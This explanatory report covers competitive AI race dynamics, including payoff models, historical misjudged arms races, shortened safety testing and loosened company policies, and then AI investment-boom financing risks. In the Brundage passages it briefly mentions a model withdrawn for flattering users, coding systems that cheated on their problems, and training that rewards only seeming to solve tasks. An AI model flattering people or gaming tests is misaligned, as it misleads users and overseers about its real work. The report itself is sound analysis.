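| **Two teams, *e* = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Two teams, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
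| **Five teams, *e* = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own when both *e* and *μ* are low. Nobody has measured *e* or *μ* for real AI developers, so the percentages are only illustrations. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, although some make a product more reliable and easier to sell. The model still casts some doubt on Kreps's hope that openness would calm a race between states, because openness about capabilities does the most harm when the leading teams are nearly level.

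### When two countries can both hold back

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), examines when two countries could both choose restraint. Without knowing what the other will choose, each country either keeps a baseline pace or accelerates and puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the restrained country's chance falls to *x*, less than 0.5. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which covers dangers such as new weapons, an AI that nobody controls, and war.

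The expected payoffs to one country are:

| | The rival holds back | The rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **The country holds back** | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| **The country accelerates** | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

Restraint on both sides is stable when

*c* > (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

The right-hand side is what a country gains in the race by accelerating while its rival holds back. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16. Suppose *c* is 10. Accelerating alone is then worth 66, while holding back together is worth 60 to each country, so both accelerate and each ends up with 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. If *c* is 30, accelerating alone is worth only 46, so neither country gains by doing it when the other holds back.

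Even with *c* at 30, a race is stable once it has begun. A country whose rival is accelerating gets 30 by accelerating too and only 14 by holding back, because it suffers the same damage either way. This result depends on the assumption that one reckless country does as much damage as two. If the second country's recklessness added more than 16 to the damage, holding back would be better even if its rival raced. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that later work might change.

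They also consider a race that lasts several rounds, in which AGI may arrive at the end of any of them and the countries earn returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Let *p* be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, *C* the return per round when both hold back, and *F* the return to a country that accelerates alone. If each country keeps to one pace throughout, restraint is stable when

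((1 − *p*) / *p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*.

With *c* at 10, the second bracket is 6. If both countries put the chance of AGI at 10% a year, the left-hand side is about 0.67, so restraint lasts if careful development earns at least that much more each year than rushing does. At 50% a year, the left-hand side is 6. Expecting AGI soon can therefore undo restraint that would otherwise last, even though the prize is the same size. But if *c* is 30, the bracket is negative and the effect reverses. The nearer AGI seems, the more the fear of disaster counts against quick profits. In this model, short timelines lead to shortcuts only among people who think the prize matters more than the danger.

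*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a harsher game, in which the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Adding shared risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation in this game too.

### Rivals who were not racing

When both restraint and racing are stable, a country's best choice depends on what it thinks its rival is doing. With *c* at 30, holding back leaves a country 14 better off than accelerating if its rival also holds back, and 16 worse off if the rival accelerates. It should accelerate only if it puts the chance that the rival is accelerating above 14 ÷ 30, or about 47%. A government that wrongly puts the chance at 80% will race against a country that is holding back. It gets 46 instead of 60, and the other country gets 14.

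In the 1940s and again in the 1950s, American experts urged their government to race for a weapon that the other side had decided not to pursue quickly. Haydn Belfield's essay *Are you really in a race?* describes how the physicist Leo Szilárd and the analyst Daniel Ellsberg helped speed up the development of nuclear weapons, even though both men hated these weapons.

Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. In August 1939, fearing that Germany would build an atomic bomb, he and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to start an American programme. Roosevelt approved one in October 1941. In June 1942 Germany decided against a comparable effort. Its physicists and its armaments minister, Albert Speer, expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the arms industry needed the workers and materials elsewhere.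 Most of the work on the American project came after Germany's decision. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in mid-1944 and took 0.4% of American GDP that year.

The Americans didn't know that Germany had dropped out of the race. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes the wartime view that any assumption other than a full German effort "would have been unsound and dangerous". In November 1944 an American intelligence team, the Alsos Mission, found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind in reactor research. The team's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, later pointed out that this was eight months before the first American test, according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project once he learned there was no German bomb, but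 nearly everyone else stayed. The museum's *The Race for the Bomb* describes how the aim had gradually shifted from deterring Germany to using the weapon first, against Japan. In July 1945 Szilárd and about 70 other scientists petitioned that the bomb be used only if Japan refused to surrender.

The decision to start the atomic bomb project was reasonable given what people knew. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) accepts that the scientists were right to push for the bomb in 1942. Continuing at full speed in late 1944 was harder to justify because the original reason no longer applied, though by then the war with Japan had provided another. Belfield thinks the project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, and that controls on them might have been easier to agree after Stalin's death in 1953. Nobody can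 test this, and it assumes that no other country would have made a serious attempt in those years.

The evidence on the "missile gap" is better, because the American forecasts survive. After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American officials feared that it would soon have enough missiles to destroy most American bombers on the ground. The CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) records how the estimates fell:

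| Date of US estimate | Estimated Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 500, some time between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers already in service |

In 1961 the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. Soviet leaders had apparently decided in 1958 to build only a few of their clumsy first missiles and wait for a better design.

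American intelligence could not see most of the Soviet Union, and analysts reasoned that a lack of evidence for missiles didn't show that there were none. According to the CIA history, they also planned to lower their estimates gradually. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the overestimates by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". American interests may also have played a part. Day's *Of myths and missiles* reports that analysts in the Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, thought the Soviets might have hundreds, while CIA analysts put the figure at no more than a dozen.

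Ellsberg, who was working on nuclear war plans at RAND, believed in the missile gap until he saw the new figures in 1961. He realised that the Soviet Union had passed up its only chance to build a force that could disarm the United States. Belfield estimates that the American build-up brought large missile forces forward by about five years. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, ICBMs also do lasting harm because they leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. Both countries would probably have built ICBMs eventually, so the harm of the build-up was mainly that they had them sooner and that it may have worsened the crises of 1961 and 1962.

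The Soviet Union broke safeguards because it misjudged its rival. It signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, but assumed that the United States would cheat and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. President Nixon had already ended the American programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people.

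Belfield chose cases in which the fear of a rival was exaggerated, but governments have also underestimated their rivals. American officials expected the Soviet Union to take about a decade to build an atomic bomb, and it took four years. These few examples can't show which mistake is more common, but they do show that a false belief about a rival can last for years after the rival has changed course, because the people best placed to correct it work in secret and have reasons not to check it.

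Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet, because it makes rivals feel threatened, pushes them to hurry, and makes it harder to discuss safety or share the benefits of AI. The AI researcher Missy Cummings has pointed out that a country can easily fake progress in AI, and that others may then spend heavily to match abilities that don't exist. AI companies' frequent releases show that they are racing each other, but it is much less clear that the Chinese government is racing for AGI. It may care more about putting existing AI to use.

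### Shortcuts that people justified by the race

Competition can push AI companies to shorten safety testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to examine its o3 model. Testers had six months for GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved said the company wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester called the change reckless and said "this is when we should be more cautious, not less", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Testers found some of GPT-4's worrying abilities only after two months, according to TechBriefly's *openai speeds ai testing sparks safety concerns* (2025), so a test lasting days might have missed them.

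OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations quicker. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, accepts in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that better methods explain some of the speedup. He doubts that they explain all of it, because if they did, companies would fix more of the known or easily discovered faults before release. His examples include a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users too much, and coding systems that cheated on the problems they were given. These faults may also have come from testing for the wrong things, which more time would not have fixed. Nobody has publicly traced a serious accident to the shortened tests of o3.

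Competition has also shaped companies' safety policies. Brundage points out that by 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each said that they might relax their safeguards if others did. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy under competitive pressure in February 2026. The new policy dropped a commitment to pause development if the company's safety measures fell behind. Futures Garden's *The AI Race* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

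The argument for such clauses is that if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one takes the lead. In the RAND model, a threat to match a rival's recklessness can keep both sides restrained, provided each can see what the other is doing. If they can't, a company may relax its safeguards because of a rumour. Two companies with the same clause can also each treat the other's move as permission for their own, much as the Soviet Union treated its suspicion of American cheating as permission to cheat. The known result so far is that Anthropic has weakened its promise, and no one outside the company can tell whether it would have paused under the old one.

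Companies have also often not put internal safeguards on their models in place, say the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, according to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026). This is weaker evidence of a race, since a company may leave safeguards off to save money or trouble. Brundage cites a 2024 RAND study on security against theft, which found that leading companies were years away from reliably keeping out the most capable state hackers. The same companies expected to build extremely capable systems within months or years. If they are right, they will build those systems before they can reliably protect them from such hackers. A hacker reportedly got into OpenAI in 2023, and in 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets. Poor security also intensifies the race, because a rival who steals a model shrinks the lead that would have let its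 owner be careful.

Governments have been more open about putting speed ahead of safety. In a January 2026 AI strategy memo, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, told the department to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what its users intend. He asked for the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, set up a board that could waive internal rules, though not laws, and told officials to seek contracts allowing any lawful use. Voss reports that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic around February for refusing to allow its technology in autonomous weapons, and that a federal judge ruled the blacklisting unlawful in August. That dispute was largely about who decides how the military uses AI, so haste explains it only in part, if at all. No accident is publicly known to have resulted from the waivers.

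Data centres have led to exceptions to environmental and energy rules. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres, partly by letting more projects skip a full environmental review. His administration's AI plan, published the same day, was titled *Winning the Race*. In May the Energy Department had ordered the J. H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to keep running, eight days before its owner meant to close it. The order cited a possible shortage of electricity in the Midwest. In July the energy secretary, Chris Wright, gave three reasons to keep more power stations open: winning the AI race, reliable supply and lower prices. By the end of September, running the Campbell plant had cost its owner a net $80 million, which it expected to recover from electricity customers. It is impossible to say how much of this came from expecting AGI, because data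 centres also serve today's users and the administration favoured coal anyway.

A company in a close race can evidently still hold a model back, at least when its own staff have found a specific danger. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, after researchers rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under the company's own safety framework. According to Voss, the pause cut off some business customers in the middle of their work. The Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported another case the following month.

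### A rehearsal in government

In a RAND policy exercise described by Predd and colleagues, the participants ready to bypass normal procedures were those who expected a first-mover advantage. RAND ran the exercise, "Two Moonshots", six times. In the scenario, American intelligence reported that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then passed a threshold it regarded as AGI and wanted direct help from the government. Participants discussed what to recommend to the president, with someone playing the National Security Advisor.

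Participants often favoured investing public money and relaxing energy regulations. Some considered giving AI laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended countering Chinese progress or speeding up American progress. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

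People given the same intelligence and the same deadline disagreed, and their recommendations matched their beliefs about the prize and the danger, as the RAND model would predict. But the exercise started with a report that the rival was racing, and Americans in the 1940s and 1950s were wrong about exactly that. Participants did question the technical claims, and they wanted the government to be able to check quickly whether an AGI would bring a lasting advantage. Such a check would cost little compared with a national emergency programme, and normal procedures give officials time to do it.

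### What delay can cost

Defenders of speed reply that following safety procedures is also dangerous if the rival really is ahead. A country that waits for perfect tests may find that a less careful or more oppressive government has built AGI first. While it waits, it may also lack the AI tools to find security flaws in its hospitals and power grids before an enemy does. Kreps prefers a faster race because a long one prolongs the period in which governments can only guess at each other's abilities. The scientists of 1942 also argued for speed, and they would have been right if Germany had gone ahead.

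The need for speed is a good reason to skip a procedure that does little for safety, such as a second form that collects the same information, but a weaker reason to skip a test that might reveal a serious fault. A military system that fails in battle doesn't help the country that fielded it first, and a stolen model may help a rival more than a month's delay would have. The argument for speed also depends on how close the rival is, which defenders of speed seldom estimate.

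Brundage also expects AI to advance quickly, and sooner than most forecasters do. In 2025 he predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable task that people can do on a computer, better and more cheaply than people. But he draws the opposite conclusion to the Pentagon's. Developers train AI on more data than people can review, understand little of how the resulting systems work, and use training methods that can reward a system for seeming to solve a problem. He argues that, so far, the best reason to think such systems safe has been that they weren't able to do much harm. As they improve, safety will depend on precautions, while competition gives everyone a reason to cut them.

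He expects this to make several kinds of crisis more likely. One is a "flash war", in which automated military systems on both sides react to each other faster than people can step in, much as trading programs did in the stock market crash of May 2010. In others, terrorists might use AI to make biological weapons, or people might lose control of an advanced system. He also thinks fast progress could tempt a state to attack a rival's programme.

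Brundage proposes common safety and security standards, ways to check that companies and countries follow them, and rewards for taking part. He thinks the United States and China could agree to keep people in charge of AI, protect the most advanced models from theft, and stop AI from spreading knowledge of weapons of mass destruction. Each might even want the other to have good security, just as each would generally prefer the other's nuclear weapons to be well guarded. Checks would start with the specialised chips that advanced AI needs, because few companies make them and large data centres are hard to hide. Knowing where the chips are doesn't reveal how they are being used, so Brundage also wants faster research into audits that don't expose a company's secrets. In the RAND model's terms, these checks would let each side see whether the other was really accelerating.

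Brundage's worry about competition doesn't depend on his forecast date being right. If AI advances more slowly than he expects, the standards will have taken some money and time, which he considers trivial compared with the sums going into AI. His confidence that countries will accept inspection is less convincing. The Soviet Union signed the biological weapons treaty and broke it, and modern AI software is much easier to hide than an anthrax factory.

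### Whether the leading companies can slow down

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They suggested measuring this by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

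Kaplan answered four days later in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text, so a company could keep racing while staying within the limit.

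In February Kaplan had defended dropping a promise that bound Anthropic alone. His willingness in December to discuss limits that bind everyone is consistent with that, and suggests that some of the companies would prefer a slower race if they could have one. In the RAND model, such companies need assurance about each other more than persuasion about the danger. Altman and Kaplan may also be acting out of self-interest, since companies near the front lose least from a rule that holds everyone in place. So far they have offered proposals and some data, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has given up a model for the sake of an agreement. A pact between the two would also leave out Google, xAI and the Chinese developers.

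Publishing the figures also carries a risk. Companies can't keep to a shared limit unless they know how capable each other's models are, but Armstrong and colleagues found that this knowledge makes a close race more dangerous when nothing restrains the racers. If OpenAI and Anthropic exchange measurements and then fail to agree on limits, each will know how little time it can spend on precautions without falling behind.

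## Investment booms built on expected AI

The race to build AGI depends on money from investors and lenders who expect large profits later. Companies spend it now on chips, buildings and power supplies. If the profits come late or turn out small, the money will already have been spent, and some of the losses will fall on people who never chose to invest in AI.

### How news moves money before productivity changes

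A news shock is a change in beliefs about future productivity that affects spending and prices before productivity changes. Suppose a haulage firm learns that driverless lorries will probably be on sale in five years. It may start building depots for them, and its shares may rise, although it can't yet move goods more cheaply.

Beaudry and Portier (2004), in *Stock Prices, News and Economic Fluctuations*, looked for such shocks in American data on share prices and productivity. They isolated the movements in share prices that were unrelated to productivity at the time and, separately, the shocks behind long-run changes in productivity. The two were almost the same, which suggests that investors had learned about the productivity gains years in advance. After such a shock, consumption, investment and hours worked rose a few years before productivity did. They attributed about half of business-cycle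 fluctuations to these shocks.

Other economists dispute the size of the effect. In the simplest models, people who expect to be richer work less and consume more, which leaves less for investment, so good news shouldn't cause a boom. Some researchers who isolated the shocks differently found that hours worked fell at first. In a later review, *News Driven Business Cycles*, Beaudry and Portier (2013) accept that economists must solve many problems before they can say how much news matters.

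If the news is wrong and productivity never rises, firms find they have built too much and stop investing. A recession can follow even though the economy can produce as much as before.

AI so far fits the first half of the pattern. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), found that current and expected demand for AI had sharply increased investment in data centres, but that AI's effect on national productivity was still small.

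### A high price without a bubble

In a bubble, an asset's price is higher than its expected earnings justify, often because buyers hope to resell it for more. A fair price for an asset with a small chance of a very large payoff can look much like a bubble price.

Take a firm whose shares will be worth 20 if transformative AI comes and 0.5 if it doesn't. If the chance of its coming is *p*, a fair price is

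20*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*).

The shares are worth 2.45 at a 10% chance and 1.475 at a 5% chance, so a fall of five percentage points in the estimate cuts the price by about 40%, even if every investor is calm and rational. Forecasters do revise their estimates, as Kokotajlo has with his dates for AGI.

Someone who pays the fair price of 2.45 still has a 90% chance of losing about 80% of the money. A crash therefore doesn't prove there was a bubble. To prove it, a critic would have to show that buyers were counting on resale, or that the evidence didn't support a 10% chance. If the evidence supported only a 2% chance, the fair price would be 0.89, and buyers would be paying nearly three times that. But experts disagree so widely about when AI will arrive that a critic can rarely show this before the crash.

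Disagreement can push prices up. Suppose half of investors put the chance at 15% and half at 5%. If it is hard to bet against the shares, the pessimists stay away and the optimists set the price at about 3.43. The buyers think this price is fair, but it is 40% above the value at the average estimate of 10%.

When a share price falls, much of the loss is a transfer to those who sold before the fall. Society as a whole loses when high prices have led companies to build things that nobody uses, or when defaults and falling spending put people out of work. This can happen even if the original price was fair.

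### Falling prices in a successful revolution

Pástor and Veronesi's *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009) explained how share prices might fall because a technology was succeeding. At first only a few small firms use the technology. If it fails, the rest of the economy hardly notices, so investors can spread the risk by holding other shares. Good news raises the firms' expected profits, but it also makes it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology, after which a disappointment would hurt nearly every firm at once. Investors can't spread that risk, so they pay less for the same expected profits. Late in the revolution, this can outweigh the rise in expected profits, and prices fall on good news. In hindsight the rise and fall look like a bubble, as with American railways and the internet, but nobody could have predicted the fall.

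Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, argue that the mechanism is unlikely to explain real bubbles. With the original settings, the model produces one only if the economy makes a single decision, on a fixed date, about whether to adopt the technology. Just before that date, a little good news can change the answer from "never" to "now", and the economy-wide risk appears all at once. If adoption can happen at any time, each piece of good news brings the expected date only slightly nearer. They approximate the share price as

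log(price) ≈ log(price if adoption were immediate) + *f* × *R*,

where *f* is the share of the remaining time that investors expect to pass before adoption, and *R* is the amount by which economy-wide risk lowers the log price. Suppose *R* is 0.5 and good news adds 0.05 to the first term. If the news lowers *f* by 0.02, the log price changes by 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, and the shares rise by about 4%. Near a fixed decision date the same news might lower *f* by 0.3. The change is then 0.05 − 0.15 = −0.10, and the shares fall by about 10%.

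If Pástor and Veronesi were right about a particular crash, prices would have fallen while profits were still improving. But Gutierrez and Ready found that internet companies' profitability fell along with their share prices in the dotcom crash. In their data, which run to the end of 2025, AI companies' share prices and profitability rose together. The market swings of 2026 look more like the valuation example, because investors have repeatedly changed their minds about AI companies' future earnings, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026).

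### The boom in late 2026

American spending on data centres and the equipment inside them is about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a 200-megawatt campus, which uses as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes, costs about $2.2 billion for the building, $0.4 billion for the power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for the computing equipment.

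He also compares the whole buildout with earlier American booms. He first projected that AI would take 2.8% of GDP a year. By October he had raised that to 3.63%, or $10.3 trillion in total, according to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*.

| Investment boom in the United States | Average share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| **Railways, 1865–1890** | 2.4% |
| **Electrification, 1905–1925** | 1.1% |
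| **Interstate highways, 1956–1973** | 1.6% |
| **Telecoms and fibre, 1996–2003** | 0.8% |
| **AI, 2025–2032 (projected)** | 3.63% |

The AI figure depends on companies carrying out their plans, and they may cancel some of them.

The largest cloud computing companies used to pay for most of their data centres out of earnings, but they now borrow heavily. The Bank of England expects their AI-related bond sales to more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, about 8% of all bonds sold by companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

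Much of the rest doesn't appear as debt. A hyperscaler signs a contract to rent a data centre, and the owner borrows against the promised rent. American accounting rules keep the lease off the tenant's balance sheet until the building is in use. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* that the European Central Bank counted more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments at eight companies. The Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion at seven, using a different method.

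Some of the demand is circular, because sellers finance their own customers. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 in an AI company, which spends it all on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 in sales, although no outside customer has paid anything. If the AI company then fails, the chipmaker has lost only what the chips cost to make, say $3. But shareholders who mistook the sales for lasting demand may have bid up the chipmaker's market value by far more than $10, and they lose that too. Carmakers and other sellers also finance their customers, and the practice is sound if the customers can pay. ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić wrote that circular financing makes it hard to tell how much demand there really is.

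Part of the demand is real. Carollo and colleagues found that companies making AI models had grown extremely fast and accounted for a noticeable part of the software industry's output, though most firms used AI lightly or not at all. Despite this growth, OpenAI still spends more than it earns. In March neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a public credit rating. Van Nieuwerburgh thought neither could have financed large data centres alone, and they were in effect relying on the hyperscalers' good credit.

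### What the boom adds to the economy

The buildout has added little to American output so far. Furman, an economist who once advised President Obama, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without it. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. He assumes that three-quarters of the extra spending went on imports, which don't count towards American GDP. He estimates that the buildout alone had raised GDP by about 0.3%, or by about 0.6% including the effect of higher share prices, which make households feel richer and spend more.

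Van Nieuwerburgh sees a much larger effect. He told Columbia Business School that "we'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers", and his paper attributes nearly all American growth in late 2025 to AI infrastructure. Imports probably explain much of the gap between his estimate and Furman's, since investment appears to add far more to growth before imported equipment is subtracted. University of Hawaiʻi News' *U.S. would be growing more slowly without AI boom* (2026) also reports that growth would have been slower, but not negative, without the boom.

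The boom may also be displacing other investment. Private investment outside data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Spending on building factories fell by 22% in the past year, though it was coming down from a peak that government subsidies had helped to create. Carollo and colleagues found that data centres had pushed up the price of memory chips, which other manufacturers also need. If high hopes for AI caused part of this, some of the harm is already happening, whether or not a crash follows.

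In Furman's simulation, if the boom ended suddenly and stocks lost their AI gains, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, which would not amount to a recession. But the model treats a bust as roughly a boom in reverse, and some effects occur only in a bust, when borrowers default, lenders stop trusting one another, and funds sell good assets to cover their losses on bad ones.

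### Warnings from central banks

Official warnings became much stronger during 2026. In January, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, still described the risks to financial stability as moderate in *Financing the AI boom* (2026). By June it was warning that an AI bust could disrupt credit as badly as the 2008 crisis, according to The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026). It was particularly worried that borrowers might pledge the same asset to several lenders. In October, the BIS bulletin *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026) reported that long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements were funding a rising share of the investment.

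In a November report, the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that trouble in one part of the financial system had become more likely to spread to others. According to the Hong Kong outlet 信報財經新聞's account of the report, *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026), share prices had recently fallen sharply on worries about AI companies but still looked high by some measures.

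The main share index in Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, fell by a record 3,737.67 points in one day, according to The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026). The fall wasn't necessarily a record in percentage terms, because the index had risen so far. The newspaper attributed the fall to uncertainty about American policy on data centres after the midterm elections, so investors may not have changed their minds about what AI can do.

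The central banks gave no probability of a crash, and warning about unlikely disasters is part of their job. The comparison with 2008 is also imperfect, because many of the borrowers then were households that couldn't afford their mortgages, while the main tenants of today's data centres are among the most profitable companies in the world. The main similarity is that it is hard to find out who would bear the losses.

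### Who pays if beliefs change

When an investment boom collapses, shareholders lose first, and they include most people with a workplace pension. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's launch in 2022. If AI companies make up a third of the value of a pension fund's shares and their share prices fall by 40%, the fund's shares lose about 13% of their value. Someone about to retire may not have time to recover from that loss, unlike a thirty-year-old, who has decades.

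When a data centre loses value, lenders bear the losses that exceed the owners' stake. Van Nieuwerburgh expects debt to cover about 70–80% of the cost of many data centre buildings and their power supplies. If a building worth 100 carries debt of 75 and its value falls to 60, the owners lose their stake of 25 and the lenders lose 15. With debt of 90, the same fall would cost the owners 10 and the lenders 30.

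Debt funds about 90% of Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. Meta sold 80% of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion, and their joint venture then borrowed $27 billion. Meta agreed to rent the site from 2029 to 2049 in five four-year periods, but it can give up all or part of the site at the end of each period. The venture would then sell whatever Meta gives up, and Meta would pay the difference if the price fell below a guaranteed minimum.

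Most of the risk therefore comes back to Meta, though its balance sheet doesn't yet show this. The lenders are safe as long as Meta can pay. Meta would be most likely to leave if AI disappointed, which is also when it would find it hardest to pay. The arrangement will cost Meta over $5 billion more in interest than ordinary borrowing would have. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta accepted this because looking like a software company, with few buildings and little debt, does more for its share price.

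The lenders behind such deals include insurers and private credit funds, which lend directly to companies. BIS economists warned in March that both were becoming more exposed to the hyperscalers, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026). Pension funds also invest in private credit, so a pensioner can be exposed to AI through both shares and loans. Many private credit funds disclose their loans to software companies, which totaled more than $500 billion by the end of 2025. Loans for AI infrastructure are much harder to trace, according to Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*

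Electricity customers may have to pay for unneeded power plants even though they never invested in AI. In many American states, a utility that builds a power plant recovers the cost from its customers over several decades. Suppose a utility builds plants for new data centres and has to recover $400 million a year. If only half the expected demand appears, its other customers may have to cover the remaining $200 million, or $200 a year for each of a million households.

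Something similar happened in the north-western United States. In the 1970s, utilities there expected demand for electricity to keep growing quickly, and the Washington Public Power Supply System began building five nuclear reactors. Demand grew much more slowly than expected, costs soared, and the supply system finished only one reactor. In 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for two of the others. Bondholders took most of those losses, while the region's electricity customers kept paying for the other two unfinished reactors for decades.

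Regulators can make data centre developers bear more of this risk. In 2025 Ohio's regulator required new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the electricity they had reserved, even if they used less, for up to 12 years. Requests for connections then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. More than half of the demand had come from developers who wouldn't commit to paying for it, so a utility that built enough for all of them would have built far too much. A spare power plant may still supply other customers or replace an older, dirtier plant, but a substation built for a data centre that stays empty is worth very little.

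### Losing money on a technology that works

Investors can lose money if transformative AI arrives later than they expected. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, included late profits among the risks he described in November, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). In the valuation example, suppose investors still see a 10% chance of transformative AI but expect the payoff of 20 to come five years later than before. If they want a return of 10% a year, that payoff is worth only 12.4 to them, and the share price falls 31%, from 2.45 to 1.69.

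Debt makes delay more dangerous. A company that has to repay its loans in 2030 can't wait for profits that arrive in 2033. Its lenders take over the data centres and sell them cheaply, and the buyers collect the profits.

Competition may also give most of the benefit to customers. If several companies can build AI that is about equally good, each has to cut its prices to keep its customers. Airlines transformed travel but earned poor returns for investors for most of their history. Investors who expect a first-mover advantage may argue that one AI company will win the market and keep its prices high. But if investors in five rival companies each assume a 40% chance that theirs will be the single winner, those chances add up to 200%, and most of them will lose.

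Progress in AI can cause losses for investors in existing AI equipment. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) warns that a data centre may stop being useful before its owner has finished paying for it, if better chips appear quickly or demand moves elsewhere. Van Nieuwerburgh adds that new chips can need so much more power and cooling that refitting an old building becomes expensive.

### What earlier booms left behind

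In the British railway mania of the 1840s, investors were right about the technology and still lost heavily. Railway shares roughly doubled between 1843 and the summer of 1845, then lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850. Spending on railway construction peaked in 1847 at around 7% of Britain's national income.

Buyers of new railway shares usually put down only a small deposit and promised to pay the rest when the company asked for it. As construction went on, the companies demanded the money, and many shareholders had to sell other assets to raise it. Today's data centre contracts similarly oblige companies to keep paying even if optimism fades.

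Companies never built about a third of the railway lines that Parliament authorised between 1844 and 1846. They built roughly 6,200 miles, more than half the length of Britain's present network. Some of these lines duplicated one another, but many still carry trains.

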